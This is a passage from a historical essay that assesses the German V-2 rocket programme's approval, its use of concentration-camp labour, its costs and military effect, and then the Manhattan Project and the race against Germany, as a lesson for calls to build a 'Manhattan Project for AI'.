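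Many of the launches that winter failed, but Hitler's attitude had changed. On 22 December 1942 Speer told Dornberger that Hitler had approved manufacture. The October flight certainly helped, but Neufeld gives at least as much weight to the war's turn against Germany and to the British raids on German cities, which made Hitler want a weapon of revenge. Neither of these developments was evidence that the missile would work better than it had seemed to in September.

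Speer put production under Gerhard Degenkolb, who was known for building locomotives. An earlier plan had aimed for no more than 300 missiles a month by September 1944. In April 1943 Degenkolb demanded 900 a month by December of that year, although many of the production drawings did not exist. Walter Thiel, who designed the engine, reportedly threatened to leave and teach at a university. Dornberger ordered his staff to follow Degenkolb's schedule anyway. Petersen suspects Dornberger realised that his own promotion of the missile had led to these demands.

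The air force had begun its own long-range weapon, the V-1 flying bomb, in 1942. On 26 May 1943 a commission of senior officials visited Peenemünde to compare the two weapons and recommended both. A week later Speer gave the whole V-2 programme the highest rating, and on 11 June his ministry recorded Hitler's order to put it before all other armaments production.

The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which boils away in storage, so the army had to build and protect a large network to supply the oxygen. In *Bottleneck*, Schmundt-Thomas (2026) found that nobody reduced or challenged the scale of this network during the war, and infers that the regime saw a strategic role for the weapon. The inference is plausible, but many German programmes escaped challenge because no one was in a position to challenge them. Hitler also temporarily cut production of the missile itself in the spring of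 1944, when he preferred the flying bomb.

### The imagined race with the United States

The V-2's backers overestimated their rivals as well as their weapon. Throughout the programme, they told their superiors that other countries, above all the United States, were also developing long-range missiles.

This argument predated the missile's design. In May 1935 Leo Zanssen, an army officer who later commanded Peenemünde, wrote that Germany had a considerable lead in rocketry and that giving it up would be "intolerable". His letter is an early example of race framing, which describes a technology as a contest in which coming second would be unbearable. The evidence for an American competitor was poor. Petersen lists a partly inaccurate report on the physicist Robert Goddard from the German military attaché in Washington, a copy of an American science newsletter, and news that someone had flown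 a small rocket across the Hudson River.

In December 1939 Dornberger claimed that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all working intensively on long-range rockets with military support. In August 1940 he noted that there had been no news of Goddard since 1938 and said the American War Department had supposedly stepped in. He treated this lack of news as evidence of a secret programme. He put Goddard about two years behind Germany in 1938, which Neufeld considers not much of an exaggeration. But he had no intelligence that the American government had since invested heavily in a missile.

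Smithsonian magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry* describes Goddard working with a few helpers on rockets for exploring the upper atmosphere. His most powerful engine produced 985 pounds of thrust, in January 1941, compared with about 55,000 for the V-2's engine. Goddard's silence had an innocent explanation, since he had always been secretive. He made his helpers swear not to discuss their work and waited ten years to announce the first flight of a liquid-fuelled rocket.

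Dornberger raised the race when he needed something, though he may also have believed in it. The film he showed Hitler in August 1941 ended with a warning about foreign competition, and that autumn he told Todt that Germany had to keep its lead "if we want to beat the Americans". Hitler seems to have believed in the race. In January 1943 he called for urgent experiments to find out whether jamming could protect Germany from American rockets, which would have been pointless if he had thought the threat was invented. Neufeld concludes that almost everyone involved accepted the race as real, and compares this with the American fear of a German atomic bomb, for which there was better cause.

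The Germans thought they were ahead and feared losing their lead, so this was not strictly a false gap, but no other country was racing them. It is unclear how much money the fear brought in. Dornberger relied on it in the summer of 1940, but the missile lost priority anyway. In 1941 he combined it with the promise of terror bombing, and we cannot tell which of the two impressed Hitler more. The fear probably mattered most inside the army, where it gave officers who already wanted the missile a reason never to pause and reconsider it.

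### The decision to use prisoners

Degenkolb's schedule required workers Germany did not have. The fighting in the east had taken skilled men from the factories, as Neufeld explained to the National WWII Museum. Peenemünde already depended on foreigners. Polish forced labourers had worked on its construction since 1940, and by April 1943 the island held more than 3,000 foreign workers and prisoners of war.

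After the war, the engineers blamed the use of concentration-camp prisoners on Hitler and on the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps. The documents show that the programme's own managers asked for them. On 12 April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, toured an aircraft factory near Berlin that used camp labour, and afterwards recommended using prisoners at Peenemünde. According to Petersen, Rudolph liked that the SS would feed and guard the workers, and that mixing nationalities would make it harder for them to organise resistance. He also thought prisoners would be better for secrecy than ordinary foreign workers, some of whom went home on leave. That month Dornberger, apparently without knowing about Rudolph's visit, noted that a planned V-2 factory in Austria could use 2,200 skilled prisoners.

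The first 200 prisoners reached Peenemünde on 17 June. They slept in the cellar of the factory, and their first job was to build a fence around it. On the night of 17 August British bombers attacked the site. A week later von Braun chaired a meeting that recommended making the missiles underground with camp labour, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Engineers*. Hitler, Speer and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, also wanted production underground. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS prisoners from Peenemünde eventually followed the machinery to tunnels near Nordhausen, where thousands of prisoners died.

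The managers did work under pressure from the SS. In the spring of 1943 Himmler had Zanssen temporarily removed from command on a flimsy accusation of disloyalty. Himmler was trying to gain control of the programme, but there is no sign that he had to force prisoners on it. Dornberger had himself sought Himmler's help since December 1942, hoping for another audience with Hitler. Petersen also cites a survey of 33 German firms by the historian Mark Spoerer, who found only one that the state had compelled to take camp labour against its managers' wishes. After years of promising more missiles than Germany could build, the V-2's managers had targets they could not meet with free workers, and they chose to use slave labour rather than give up the targets.

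### "Too late"

In his memoirs, Dornberger portrayed the missile as a war-winning weapon that Hitler's scepticism held back until it was too late. He wrote that Hitler had denied it top priority since the winter of 1939, and had dreamed in March 1943 that no such missile would ever reach England. On 7 July 1943, by his account, Hitler watched a film of the October flight, declared that the missile could decide the war, and apologised for having doubted it.

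The dates do not fit Dornberger's account of the July meeting. Hitler had approved manufacture of the missile more than six months earlier, and had given it priority over all other armaments a month before the meeting. Dornberger also did not mention the meeting of August 1941, and he is the only source for the dream.

The struggles over priority did not delay development very much either. Neufeld found only three occasions, all in 1940, when they seriously disrupted contracts for important components. The head of guidance at Peenemünde reported at the end of that year that his staff had met their goals almost everywhere. He had little reason to hide shortages, since the programme's managers were then complaining loudly about them, though he may have made progress sound better than it was for his superiors. Neufeld estimates, though he admits he is uncertain, that the disputes delayed the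 programme by a few months at most, and that overcrowding at the top priority level may have added a few more.

The factory suffered long delays, but finishing it sooner would only have produced defective missiles. When the army began test launches in Poland in the winter of 1943 to 1944, missiles kept breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. The V-2 entered service in September 1944, three years after the date Dornberger had promised Brauchitsch. Technical problems took up most of that time, but some of the gap came from the deadline itself, because the original target had been 1943 and Dornberger promised 1941 to win priority.

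In his later essay on the wonder-weapon myth, Neufeld argues that the V-2 came too early, because it had neither accurate guidance nor a nuclear warhead, and without them a ballistic missile could do little to change a war. The German army never planned to combine the missile with an atomic bomb, because it did not think anyone could build such a bomb before the war ended.

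## What the V-2 cost and what it achieved

The Germans fired about 3,000 V-2s between September 1944 and March 1945, nearly all at London and Antwerp. The rockets killed about 5,000 people and did little to slow the Allied advance. Historians broadly agree that the missile was a poor use of Germany's resources. It is harder to say how poor, because that depends on which costs we count and what Germany could have made instead.

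### Two billion marks

Neufeld puts the cost of the army's rocket programme at around two billion marks. Other accounts give the same total for the V-1 and V-2 together and call it conservative, so the figure is only a rough guide. Including the V-1 makes only a modest difference because it was so cheap. Germany built about 30,000 V-1s, and at a tenth of a V-2's price they would have cost little more than 200 million marks to make.

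Building the rockets took less than a quarter of the money. The government paid about 450 million marks for some 6,000 rockets, or 75,000 marks each, excluding the warhead and guidance system. Much of the rest must have gone to research, test stands, factories and ground equipment.

The price of a V-2 fell from about 100,000 marks in January 1944 to about 50,000 in March 1945. Georg Rickhey, who ran the underground factory near Nordhausen, estimated for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of work and the thousandth took 7,500. He expected the ten-thousandth to take 3,500 hours and cost about 56,000 marks, but the factory never built that many.

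The number of V-2s built is uncertain. Rickhey estimated 6,915, while the records of Speer's ministry show 5,951. Some of Rickhey's figures for early 1945 were probably planned rather than actual output. He thought tests had used about 3,000 rockets, nearly as many as the Germans fired at the enemy. If so, Germany had to build about two V-2s for each one it used in combat.

Two billion marks was worth about $500 million at the time, roughly a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. The German economy was somewhat more than a quarter the size of the American one, so the two projects placed a similar burden on their countries, with Germany's slightly lighter. The comparison is crude because official exchange rates are a poor guide to wartime economies with controlled prices, and because Germany spread its spending over more than a decade, while the United States spent most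 of its money in three years. Still, relative to the size of its economy, Germany made a commitment of roughly the same order to a weapon that carried one tonne of ordinary explosive.

### Where the rockets fell

*The Long-Range Rocket Offensive*, an appendix to a British history of the country's defence, used records from both sides to count 1,403 launches against England. Only 1,054 of those rockets, about three quarters, came down on British soil. Of the 1,359 that the Germans aimed at London, 517 (38 per cent) landed in the London civil defence region and another 378 fell on the neighbouring county of Essex. The remaining 44 were aimed at Norwich and Ipswich, and apparently none hit either.

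British intelligence caused some of this inaccuracy. It controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them report that the rockets were flying too far, which led the Germans to shorten their aim. But the V-2 was also inaccurate without this deception. In March 1945, German crews fired eleven at the bridge at Remagen, which American troops had captured. The closest missed by at least 500 yards, and one landed as far away as Cologne.

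Antwerp received about 1,610 V-2s, more than London. It was also the more important military target, because the Allied armies needed its port for supplies. The rockets devastated parts of the city but did not put the port out of action.

In Britain, V-2s killed 2,754 people, about two for every launch, and seriously injured some 6,500. A few rockets killed far more than the average. One killed 160 people at a Woolworths shop in south-east London, and another killed 567 at a crowded cinema in Antwerp. Historic England notes that a single V-2 could damage more than 600 houses.

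In an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld estimates that the V-2 attacks killed about 5,000 people. The figure of 9,000 given in some accounts is hard to believe. V-1s and V-2s together killed about 4,100 people at Antwerp. Even if V-2s had caused all of those deaths, they would have killed fewer than 6,900 people in Britain and Antwerp, which received 95 per cent of the rockets.

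More people died producing the V-2 than in V-2 attacks. The Mittelbau camp system supplied labour to the underground factory, and up to 25,000 of its prisoners, about 30 per cent, died. Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that at least 10,000 of these deaths were attributable to the V-2. This estimate involves judgement, because prisoners also built flying bombs and dug other tunnels, and many were already dying when they arrived from camps further east. Even this lower figure is twice the number of people the rockets killed.

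The treatment of the prisoners also made the rocket worse. About 6,000 slave labourers worked on the V-weapons underground, alongside 3,100 Germans. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the factory struggled to maintain its standards because so many workers died and constantly had to be replaced. The hardest parts to make were the small control devices in the tail, and prisoners could easily sabotage a rocket by letting dust into them.

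Dornberger had promised in 1942 that the missile would cause panic, but there was no mass panic that might have damaged the British war effort. The British government had feared panic too, and at first let people believe that gas mains were exploding. Londoners were soon joking about "flying gas mains". The V-2 may have been less frightening than the V-1 because it flew faster than sound, so people couldn't hear it coming as they could the V-1's engine.

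### Dornberger's calculation

While the British held Dornberger as a prisoner after the war, they recorded him saying that he had begged Hitler to stop the propaganda about the V-weapons, because nobody could expect more from one tonne of explosive. In his memoirs he defended the missile more readily, arguing that it had been cheaper than a bomber.

He argued that a German bomber survived only five or six flights over England and dropped six to eight tonnes of bombs in that time. He priced a V-2 at 38,000 marks and put the loss of a bomber and its trained crew at about thirty times that, or 1,140,000 marks. At about seven tonnes per bomber, this came to roughly 160,000 marks per tonne. The V-2 delivered one tonne for 38,000 marks, about a quarter as much.

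This is a sensible way to compare a one-shot weapon with a reusable one, but Dornberger chose numbers that favoured the rocket. A bomber that lasts five or six flights has about an 18 per cent chance of being lost on each. That is two-thirds of the American loss rate at Schweinfurt in October 1943, and no air force could have kept up a campaign for long with losses that high.

An economist who studies the war as a hobby has compiled German loss rates from other periods, including about 5.4 per cent per flight on the western front after the Battle of Britain and 0.7 per cent on the eastern front. At the western rate, a bomber would last about 19 flights. Dornberger's figures imply a load of about 1.3 tonnes per flight, so the bomber would deliver 24 tonnes in its lifetime, at about 47,000 marks per tonne. At the eastern rate, it would last 142 flights and the cost would fall to about 6,000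 marks per tonne.

Dornberger's price for the bomber is also doubtful. A Junkers 88, one of Germany's main bombers, cost about 350,000 marks to build, so he must have valued the crew and everything else at nearly 800,000. That is a lot to assume, though not absurd, since training a crew uses up fuel, aircraft and instructors' time. The Junkers could also carry about two tonnes, rather more than the load he implied.

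The table shows how the rocket's side of the calculation changes as its price includes more of the real costs. The figures are based on a one-tonne warhead and the British record of where the rockets fell.

| What the price includes | Marks per rocket fired | Marks per tonne landing in Britain | Marks per tonne landing in the London region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dornberger's figure | 38,000 | 51,000 | 100,000 |
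| Production, March 1945 | 50,000 | 67,000 | 131,000 |
| Production, January 1944 | 100,000 | 133,000 | 263,000 |
| All rockets built, shared among the 3,000 fired | 150,000 | 200,000 | 394,000 |
| The whole programme, shared among the 3,000 fired | 670,000 | 892,000 | 1,761,000 |

If every rocket had reached Britain, a V-2 at Dornberger's price of 38,000 marks would have been slightly cheaper per tonne than a bomber that lasted 19 flights. At 50,000 marks per rocket, the bomber would have been slightly cheaper. Some rockets failed to reach Britain, and allowing for them makes the bomber cheaper even at 38,000 marks per rocket.

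The last column favours the bomber, since bomber crews also missed their targets. But bombing is still cheaper than firing V-2s at 50,000 marks each, as long as more than 36 per cent of the bombs fall in the London region. German crews could probably have managed that, given how often they had found London in the winter of 1940 to 1941.

The comparison depends most on whether the V-2's cost includes the whole programme. Correcting the bomber's life changes the result by a factor of about three and a half, while including the full programme cost raises the price of a rocket more than thirteenfold from its March 1945 level. With that cost included, bombers would have delivered more explosives for the money even at the loss rate Dornberger assumed. At his price, two billion marks would have paid for about 1,750 bombers with their crews. If each had dropped only seven tonnes before the British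 shot it down, they would have delivered about 12,000 tonnes, four times as much as all the V-2s.

Firing the V-2 was much easier to defend than developing it. The decisions of the 1930s should be judged by the full cost, because the army could still have saved nearly all of the money then. By September 1944 Germany had spent most of it and could not get it back by leaving finished rockets in storage. For the officers who fired them, the right comparison was between the cost of another rocket and the cost of another bomber. Flying over England had also become more dangerous since 1941, and Germany was running out of fuel and pilots, so five or six flights per bomber may by then have been a fair guess.

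### The cheaper missile

By 1944 the air force's V-1 flying bomb was a better alternative to the V-2 than the bomber was. It was a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine, and it needed little precision work. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that a V-1 took about 800 hours to build, excluding the warhead, around a ninth of the time for the thousandth V-2. Neufeld estimates that the V-2 cost at least ten times as much as the V-1. Their warheads were about the same size.

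The V-1 was slow enough for the British to shoot down. According to the Survey's investigators, fighters destroyed about 40 per cent of those approaching England, guns 13 per cent, and barrage balloon cables another 2 or 3 per cent. The defences improved quickly, and Historic England says that by August 1944 they were stopping more than three quarters of the V-1s.

Even so, the V-1 killed more people for the money. It killed 6,184 people in Britain. If the Germans launched 7,500 at the country, as the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated, each killed about 0.8 people, compared with two for each V-2. Because a V-1 cost a tenth as much, it killed about four times as many people per mark. This estimate is rough, partly because it is unclear how many launches to count. Neufeld gives a total of about 22,000 V-1s for all targets, while the Survey's estimates for Britain and Antwerp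 add up to only 14,050. Most of the difference may be V-1s that crashed or exploded at launch. The Survey counted another 5,000 to 6,000 of these. Even if all of them had been meant for Britain, the V-1 would still have killed more than twice as many people per mark as the V-2.

The Allies could counter the V-1, so they spent more on stopping it. In 1943 the Germans began building nearly 100 launching sites in northern France, which might have fired more than 1,000 flying bombs a day. The American Eighth Air Force alone made more than 200 attacks on V-weapon sites before 10 June 1944. The bombing forced the Germans to abandon their original sites and build simpler ones. Over thirteen months, Allied strategic bombers dropped 15.5 per cent of their bomb tonnage on V-weapon targets.

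That is the most impressive number in the V-weapons' favour, but it overstates what the Allies gave up. The Survey judged the diversion to be much smaller. Raids on northern France were short, and crews could presumably fly some of them on days when cloud made raids on Germany pointless. Much of the bombing also took place before any V-weapon had landed in England, so the Allies were responding to what they feared the weapons would do. Some of it fell on bunkers from which the Germans had planned to launch V-2s, so we cannot credit all of it to the V-1.

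Countermeasures against the V-2 in flight were trivial by comparison. The British tried to jam its radio guidance, though most V-2s had none. They also studied shooting it down with anti-aircraft guns, and by March 1945 had calculated that 2,000 shells would give them a one in sixty chance of destroying a single rocket. The course of the war made the plan obsolete before they could try it.

The V-2's one real advantage over the V-1 was its range, about 210 miles compared with about 150. It could still hit London from the Netherlands after the Allies overran northern France in the late summer of 1944. The Germans could then reach England with V-1s only by launching small numbers from bombers. Antwerp, however, was within range of both weapons.

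Germany might have built more V-1 flying bombs if it had given up the V-2 rocket. Hitler wanted 9,000 V-1s a month, but output never rose above about 3,000 because the programme did not get enough sheet steel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey thought that the mills were producing enough steel and that Hitler could have allocated it to the V-1. The V-2 also used sheet steel, in its tail and combustion chamber. We do not know how much that steel would have helped, and any extra V-1s would still have had to get past the British defences. But if Germany was determined to bombard cities, the V-1 was a much cheaper way to do it than the V-2.

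### Twenty-four thousand fighters

Many writers say that the V-weapons took as much German industrial effort as 24,000 fighter aircraft would have. They usually credit the figure to the Survey and describe it as an estimate for V-weapons in the last year and a half of the war. It therefore includes the V-1 as well as the V-2, though people often apply it to the V-2 alone.

Germany reported making 45,800 fighters between July 1943 and December 1944, so another 24,000 would have been an increase of about half. The 24,000 figure is plausible for the whole V-weapons effort but much too high for making the missiles alone. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked for RAF Bomber Command during the war, wrote that a V-2 cost as much as a high-performance fighter. By that measure, Germany gave up about 6,000 fighters to build its V-2s and, counting each V-1 at a tenth of that price, another 3,000 to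 build its V-1s. Getting from 9,000 to 24,000 means either including a great deal of spending on research, factories and launching sites, or assuming a cheaper fighter. Dividing the full two billion marks by 24,000 gives about 83,000 marks per fighter, close to the average price of a V-2.

It also converts one kind of effort into another without predicting what Germany would have built instead. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that little V-weapon production came directly out of the aircraft industry. The weapons affected aircraft production mainly indirectly, because Hitler's insistence on them sometimes seriously disrupted the supply of materials and labour to aircraft factories. Those factories would have had little use for many of the resources involved, such as the V-2's liquid-oxygen plants and the roughly one-third of Germany's fuel alcohol that it used.

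Extra fighters would also have needed fuel and pilots, and by autumn 1944 Germany had too little of either to make full use of its existing aircraft. Several thousand more fighters in late 1943, when fuel was less scarce, might have greatly increased American losses in the raids. But the factories did not begin making V-2s in quantity until 1944, so cancelling production would have freed most of the labour and materials too late to build those fighters.

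Radar is a more convincing example of what Germany gave up. Early in 1943 Dornberger wanted more factory capacity for the rocket's electronics and sought Himmler's help in getting it. According to Neufeld, Dornberger said explicitly that the radar programme would have to suffer. Growing numbers of bombers were then attacking German cities, and the firms and engineers who made the rocket's electronics could have worked on detecting them instead. This switch needed no extra aviation fuel, and Germany could have started it well before the V-2 went into mass production.

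Anti-aircraft missiles would have been a riskier alternative. The army and air force began developing one together in September 1942, using the same expertise as the V-2. But Germany never put an anti-aircraft missile into service, and moving the V-2's engineers to that work might have produced only another advanced weapon that was not ready.

Neufeld suggests that the V-2 may have shortened the war, as its supporters had promised, but in the Allies' favour. Dyson went further and compared the programme to unilateral disarmament by Hitler, which is an exaggeration because the German army went on fighting with millions of men and large numbers of conventional weapons. Neufeld's suggestion is reasonable, but he also argues that Germany had effectively lost by the end of 1941, when it was fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together. If he is right, better spending could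 have delayed Germany's defeat but not prevented it.

### Too late, too early, or useful to someone else

Even the United States Strategic Bombing Survey makes a modest version of the claim that the V-2 came too late. Its investigators thought the outcome for London might have been considerably different if the attacks had begun a year earlier with ten times as many rockets.

Ten times as many rockets would have meant firing about 2,000 a month at England alone, but the factories never produced more than about 900 a month in total. In early 1944 about 80 per cent of the rockets were still bursting in the air before reaching their targets. Alcohol and oxygen were also in limited supply, so Rickhey thought even Hitler's wish to open the campaign with 5,000 rockets was impractical. An earlier and larger campaign would therefore have required a different rocket and a much larger industry.

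Such a campaign might not have been decisive anyway. Ten times as many rockets would have delivered about 10,500 tonnes of explosive to England, little more than half the weight of bombs that the Allies dropped on one fuel plant, at Leuna. They might have killed 27,000 people. That would have been a catastrophe for London, but people in German cities kept going to work under much worse bombing.

Most later judgements of the V-2 as a weapon are severe. Neufeld credits Speer and the German historian Heinz Dieter Hölsken with showing that its strategic importance was minimal, and he calls the programme Germany's "most conspicuous waste" of scientific and engineering resources. Rickhey told the Americans that in 1943 he had thought random hits would not justify the rocket's cost. He had good reason to distance himself from the V-2 when he spoke to them, but the results support his judgement.

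Neufeld's view that the V-2 came too early explains its failure better than the claim that it came too late, but it is mainly an argument against mass production. If the technology was immature, Germany could have continued the research on a smaller scale and built the factories later. It chose to build 6,000 rockets because its leaders wanted a weapon for the war they were already fighting.

Other countries gained much more from the work. The Americans took about 300 railway wagons of V-2 parts, along with von Braun, Dornberger and more than 100 of their colleagues. They used rebuilt V-2s to study the upper atmosphere, and von Braun's team later helped launch the first American satellite. The Soviet Union launched its own copy of the V-2 in 1948 and developed larger missiles from it. China's first ballistic missile was a licensed copy of one of these. France recruited about 30 German engineers,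 whose work contributed to a line of rockets that eventually led to the European Ariane.

In his interview with the National WWII Museum, Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. Because he is judging what would have happened without the V-2, it is best to treat his estimate as an upper limit. The United States and the Soviet Union both had their own rocket engineers before the Germans arrived. The Soviet Union also kept its German team on an island in a lake, told them little about Soviet progress, and had sent them home by 1953, four years before it launched Sputnik. But the V-2 proved to engineers in both countries that a large liquid-fuelled rocket could fly, and it saved them years of testing pumps, engines and guidance systems.

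Even so, the V-2 was not a good investment for Germany, which spent two billion marks on it. The Americans and Soviets received most of the benefit, and got the technology cheaply because Germany had already paid for the research. Whether the world as a whole gained is harder to say, since the same technology made it possible both to explore space and to destroy a city on another continent within half an hour.

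The atomic bomb greatly increased the damage a ballistic missile could do for its cost. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of explosive. It was too heavy for a V-2, but if a rocket costing 100,000 marks could have carried a warhead of that power, it would have delivered the equivalent of 15,000 tonnes of explosive at less than seven marks per tonne, excluding the cost of the bomb. A miss of a few miles would also have mattered much less.

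## The atomic bomb and the four-year monopoly, 1939 to 1949

The atomic bomb supports the belief in decisive technology far better than the bomber or the V-2 does. It worked at its first test, it wrecked two Japanese cities within three days, and Japan offered to surrender the day after the second attack. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI have this record in mind. But the bomb's builders thought they were racing Germany, whose bomb programme barely existed, and the United States gained surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union in its four years as the only country with the weapon.

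### Why it worked

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $2.2 billion up to 1946. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending.

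In some ways the Manhattan Project was no better run than the V-2 programme. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly a fifteenth of the eventual cost. James Marshall, the army officer first put in charge, later said he had never heard of atomic fission but knew that nobody could build four such plants for the $90 million available. Secrecy shielded the project from critics. According to Stine, the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave his department unlimited funding, although they knew almost nothing about the project.

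Fission releases so much energy that the atomic bomb's builders could get a great deal wrong and still produce a devastating weapon. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, releases as much energy as roughly 17,000 tonnes of ordinary explosive if all of it fissions. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and only about one kilogram fissioned, but it still destroyed the city. The V-2 carried a one-tonne warhead and had no such margin for error.

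Scientists could also check the most important number, the amount of uranium a bomb would need, early and cheaply. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tonnes, so an existing bomber could carry it. The first American research grant, a month earlier, was $6,000. Spending then rose roughly in step with the evidence. Roosevelt sped up the work in October 1941, after a British committee had endorsed the idea. He approved a $90 million plan in June 1942 and gave final approval that December, the month of the first controlled chain reaction. The German army, by contrast, had ordered a V-2 factory four years before the missile's first successful flight.

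The Americans did take expensive risks. More than 80 per cent of the money went on plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium, the other usable explosive. In 1942 the project's leaders chose to pursue five production methods at once because they did not know which would work. They also kept a second bomb design in reserve. They needed it in 1944, when plutonium from the new reactors turned out to be unsuitable for the simple design, which fires one piece of metal into another. The laboratory at Los Alamos switched to the second design, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium.

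The bomb also depended on the B-29, a long-range bomber that the United States had developed separately at even greater expense, and on Japan being unable to keep such aircraft out by 1945. With those advantages, the two bombs cost about four times as much as the V-2s and released twelve times as much energy as all the V-2s fired in the war, equal to about 36,000 tonnes of explosive.

### The race against Germany

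In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. It warned of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and urged the government to secure uranium and support research. The letter, which popular accounts often treat as the start of the Manhattan Project, produced only a committee and $6,000. When the British sent their much more encouraging findings in 1941, the committee's chairman locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a scientist on the British project, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied.

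Fear of Germany mattered more once the project needed large sums. The officials who proposed the $90 million plan cited the danger of a German bomb, and Roosevelt approved it on 17 June 1942.

That same month Germany decided not to try to build a bomb. Speer, who was looking for new weapons, met the country's nuclear physicists. Their leader, Werner Heisenberg, was sceptical, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Small-scale research continued, which the Deutsches Museum attributes partly to Heisenberg's argument that the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Fear of a rival therefore helped keep even this small programme going.

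The American estimate of the time needed was similar, yet the two governments made opposite decisions between the autumn of 1941 and the middle of 1942. According to the historian Mark Walker, as summarised in the review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Germany gave the work a low priority because a bomb looked too difficult to build during the war, while the Allies expanded theirs because a bomb might prove decisive if the war dragged on. Historians still argue about how hard the German physicists tried with the resources they had, but nobody thinks they had an industrial programme.

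The Allies took a long time to establish this. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) contends that the British had worked it out well before they told Washington at the end of 1943, because the German radio traffic they were reading mentioned rockets, jets and new submarines but nothing atomic. This was still only an inference from silence, but it was better than the one Dornberger drew from Goddard's silence, because the British knew they were intercepting other German secrets. Other accounts put the discovery later. The Americans set up the Alsos Mission in 1943 to investigate German research, and in November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

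Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project because the German threat had disappeared. He heard the news from a British colleague that autumn. Rotblat later said that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information.

### Was it a mistake to build the bomb?

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that the race was a mistake and that it mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared its consequences. Belfield thinks only the belief that Hitler might get the bomb first could have persuaded scientists like Szilard to press for one and then build it. Without them, he argues, the United States would not have rushed to build a bomb during the war and would have struggled to justify the expense in peacetime. The Soviet bomb would also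 have come later, because the Soviets learned so much from spying on the Americans. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the world might have had a better chance of controlling it.

Belfield is clearly right that no German programme threatened the Allies. A ten-year delay is much more doubtful. Britain had started its own project before the Americans took the idea seriously, and the discovery of fission was public knowledge. In October 1942, Stalin reportedly told his scientists that such weapons would dominate the world, although he was reacting partly to intelligence about the Anglo-American work. A government could also have spent 0.4 per cent of GDP on a bomb in peacetime, since the United States spent that share on Apollo in the programme's peak year to beat the Soviet Union to a goal with much less military value. A postwar government that knew a bomb was feasible and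 distrusted Stalin would probably have paid for one. A delay of several years seems likely, and ten years looks like the plausible maximum.

It is also hard to know whether a later bomb would have been safer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven plans for international control between 1944 and 1946, all of which failed. Different leaders might have reached an agreement if the bomb had come later. But two hostile states might also have built it at about the same time, without first seeing what it did to a city.

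Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act as they did, given what they knew. The project cost at most 2 per cent of one year's American output (five years at no more than 0.4 per cent each). Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have done damage worth one year's output, which is surely too low. Then the project was worth its cost if an American bomb cut the chance of that damage by two percentage points.

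This arithmetic would justify racing against almost any imaginable rival, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence that the rival is real. In June 1942 that evidence was good. German scientists had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the best physicists alive, and the Deutsches Museum judges that the two countries' projects had achieved similar results until that summer. American leaders erred more by failing to guess what Germany was deciding that month than by misreading the past. Heisenberg later said he had tried to tell Allied scientists, through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that Germany was not building a bomb, but Walker's reviewer notes that the Allies would probably have taken such a message for disinformation.

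The decision looks worse as the war goes on. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, said in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum that the Americans had to assume a full German effort "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary." This was a sensible rule for a few months in 1942, but keeping it meant giving no weight to the lack of evidence for a German bomb, and made it urgent to find out the truth. The British should have shared what they knew, and the Americans should have sent the Alsos Mission sooner. By November 1944 the project had been through its most expensive year, so stopping would have saved relatively little money. The government also had other reasons to continue, chiefly the war with Japan and the power it expected to gain after the war. But it had approved the project as insurance against Hitler, and it never reconsidered the project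 on these new grounds with similar care.

### Did the bomb make Japan surrender?

The order of events makes it difficult to separate the causes of Japan's surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 8 August the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and early the next day its troops invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. The Americans bombed Nagasaki a few hours later. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor could keep his position, and on 15 August he announced the surrender on the radio.

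The traditional view is that the bomb gave the emperor and the ministers who wanted peace a reason to overrule the army. In his surrender broadcast, the emperor mentioned the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb". By his foreign minister's account, he had said on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration of war, that the war must end. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan's leaders had been hoping that Moscow would arrange a negotiated peace, and their plans for a last battle depended on Soviet neutrality. American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities without forcing a surrender, so losing another city changed Japan's situation less than the Soviet entry did. When the emperor addressed his troops on 17 August, he cited the Soviet entry but did not mention the bomb.

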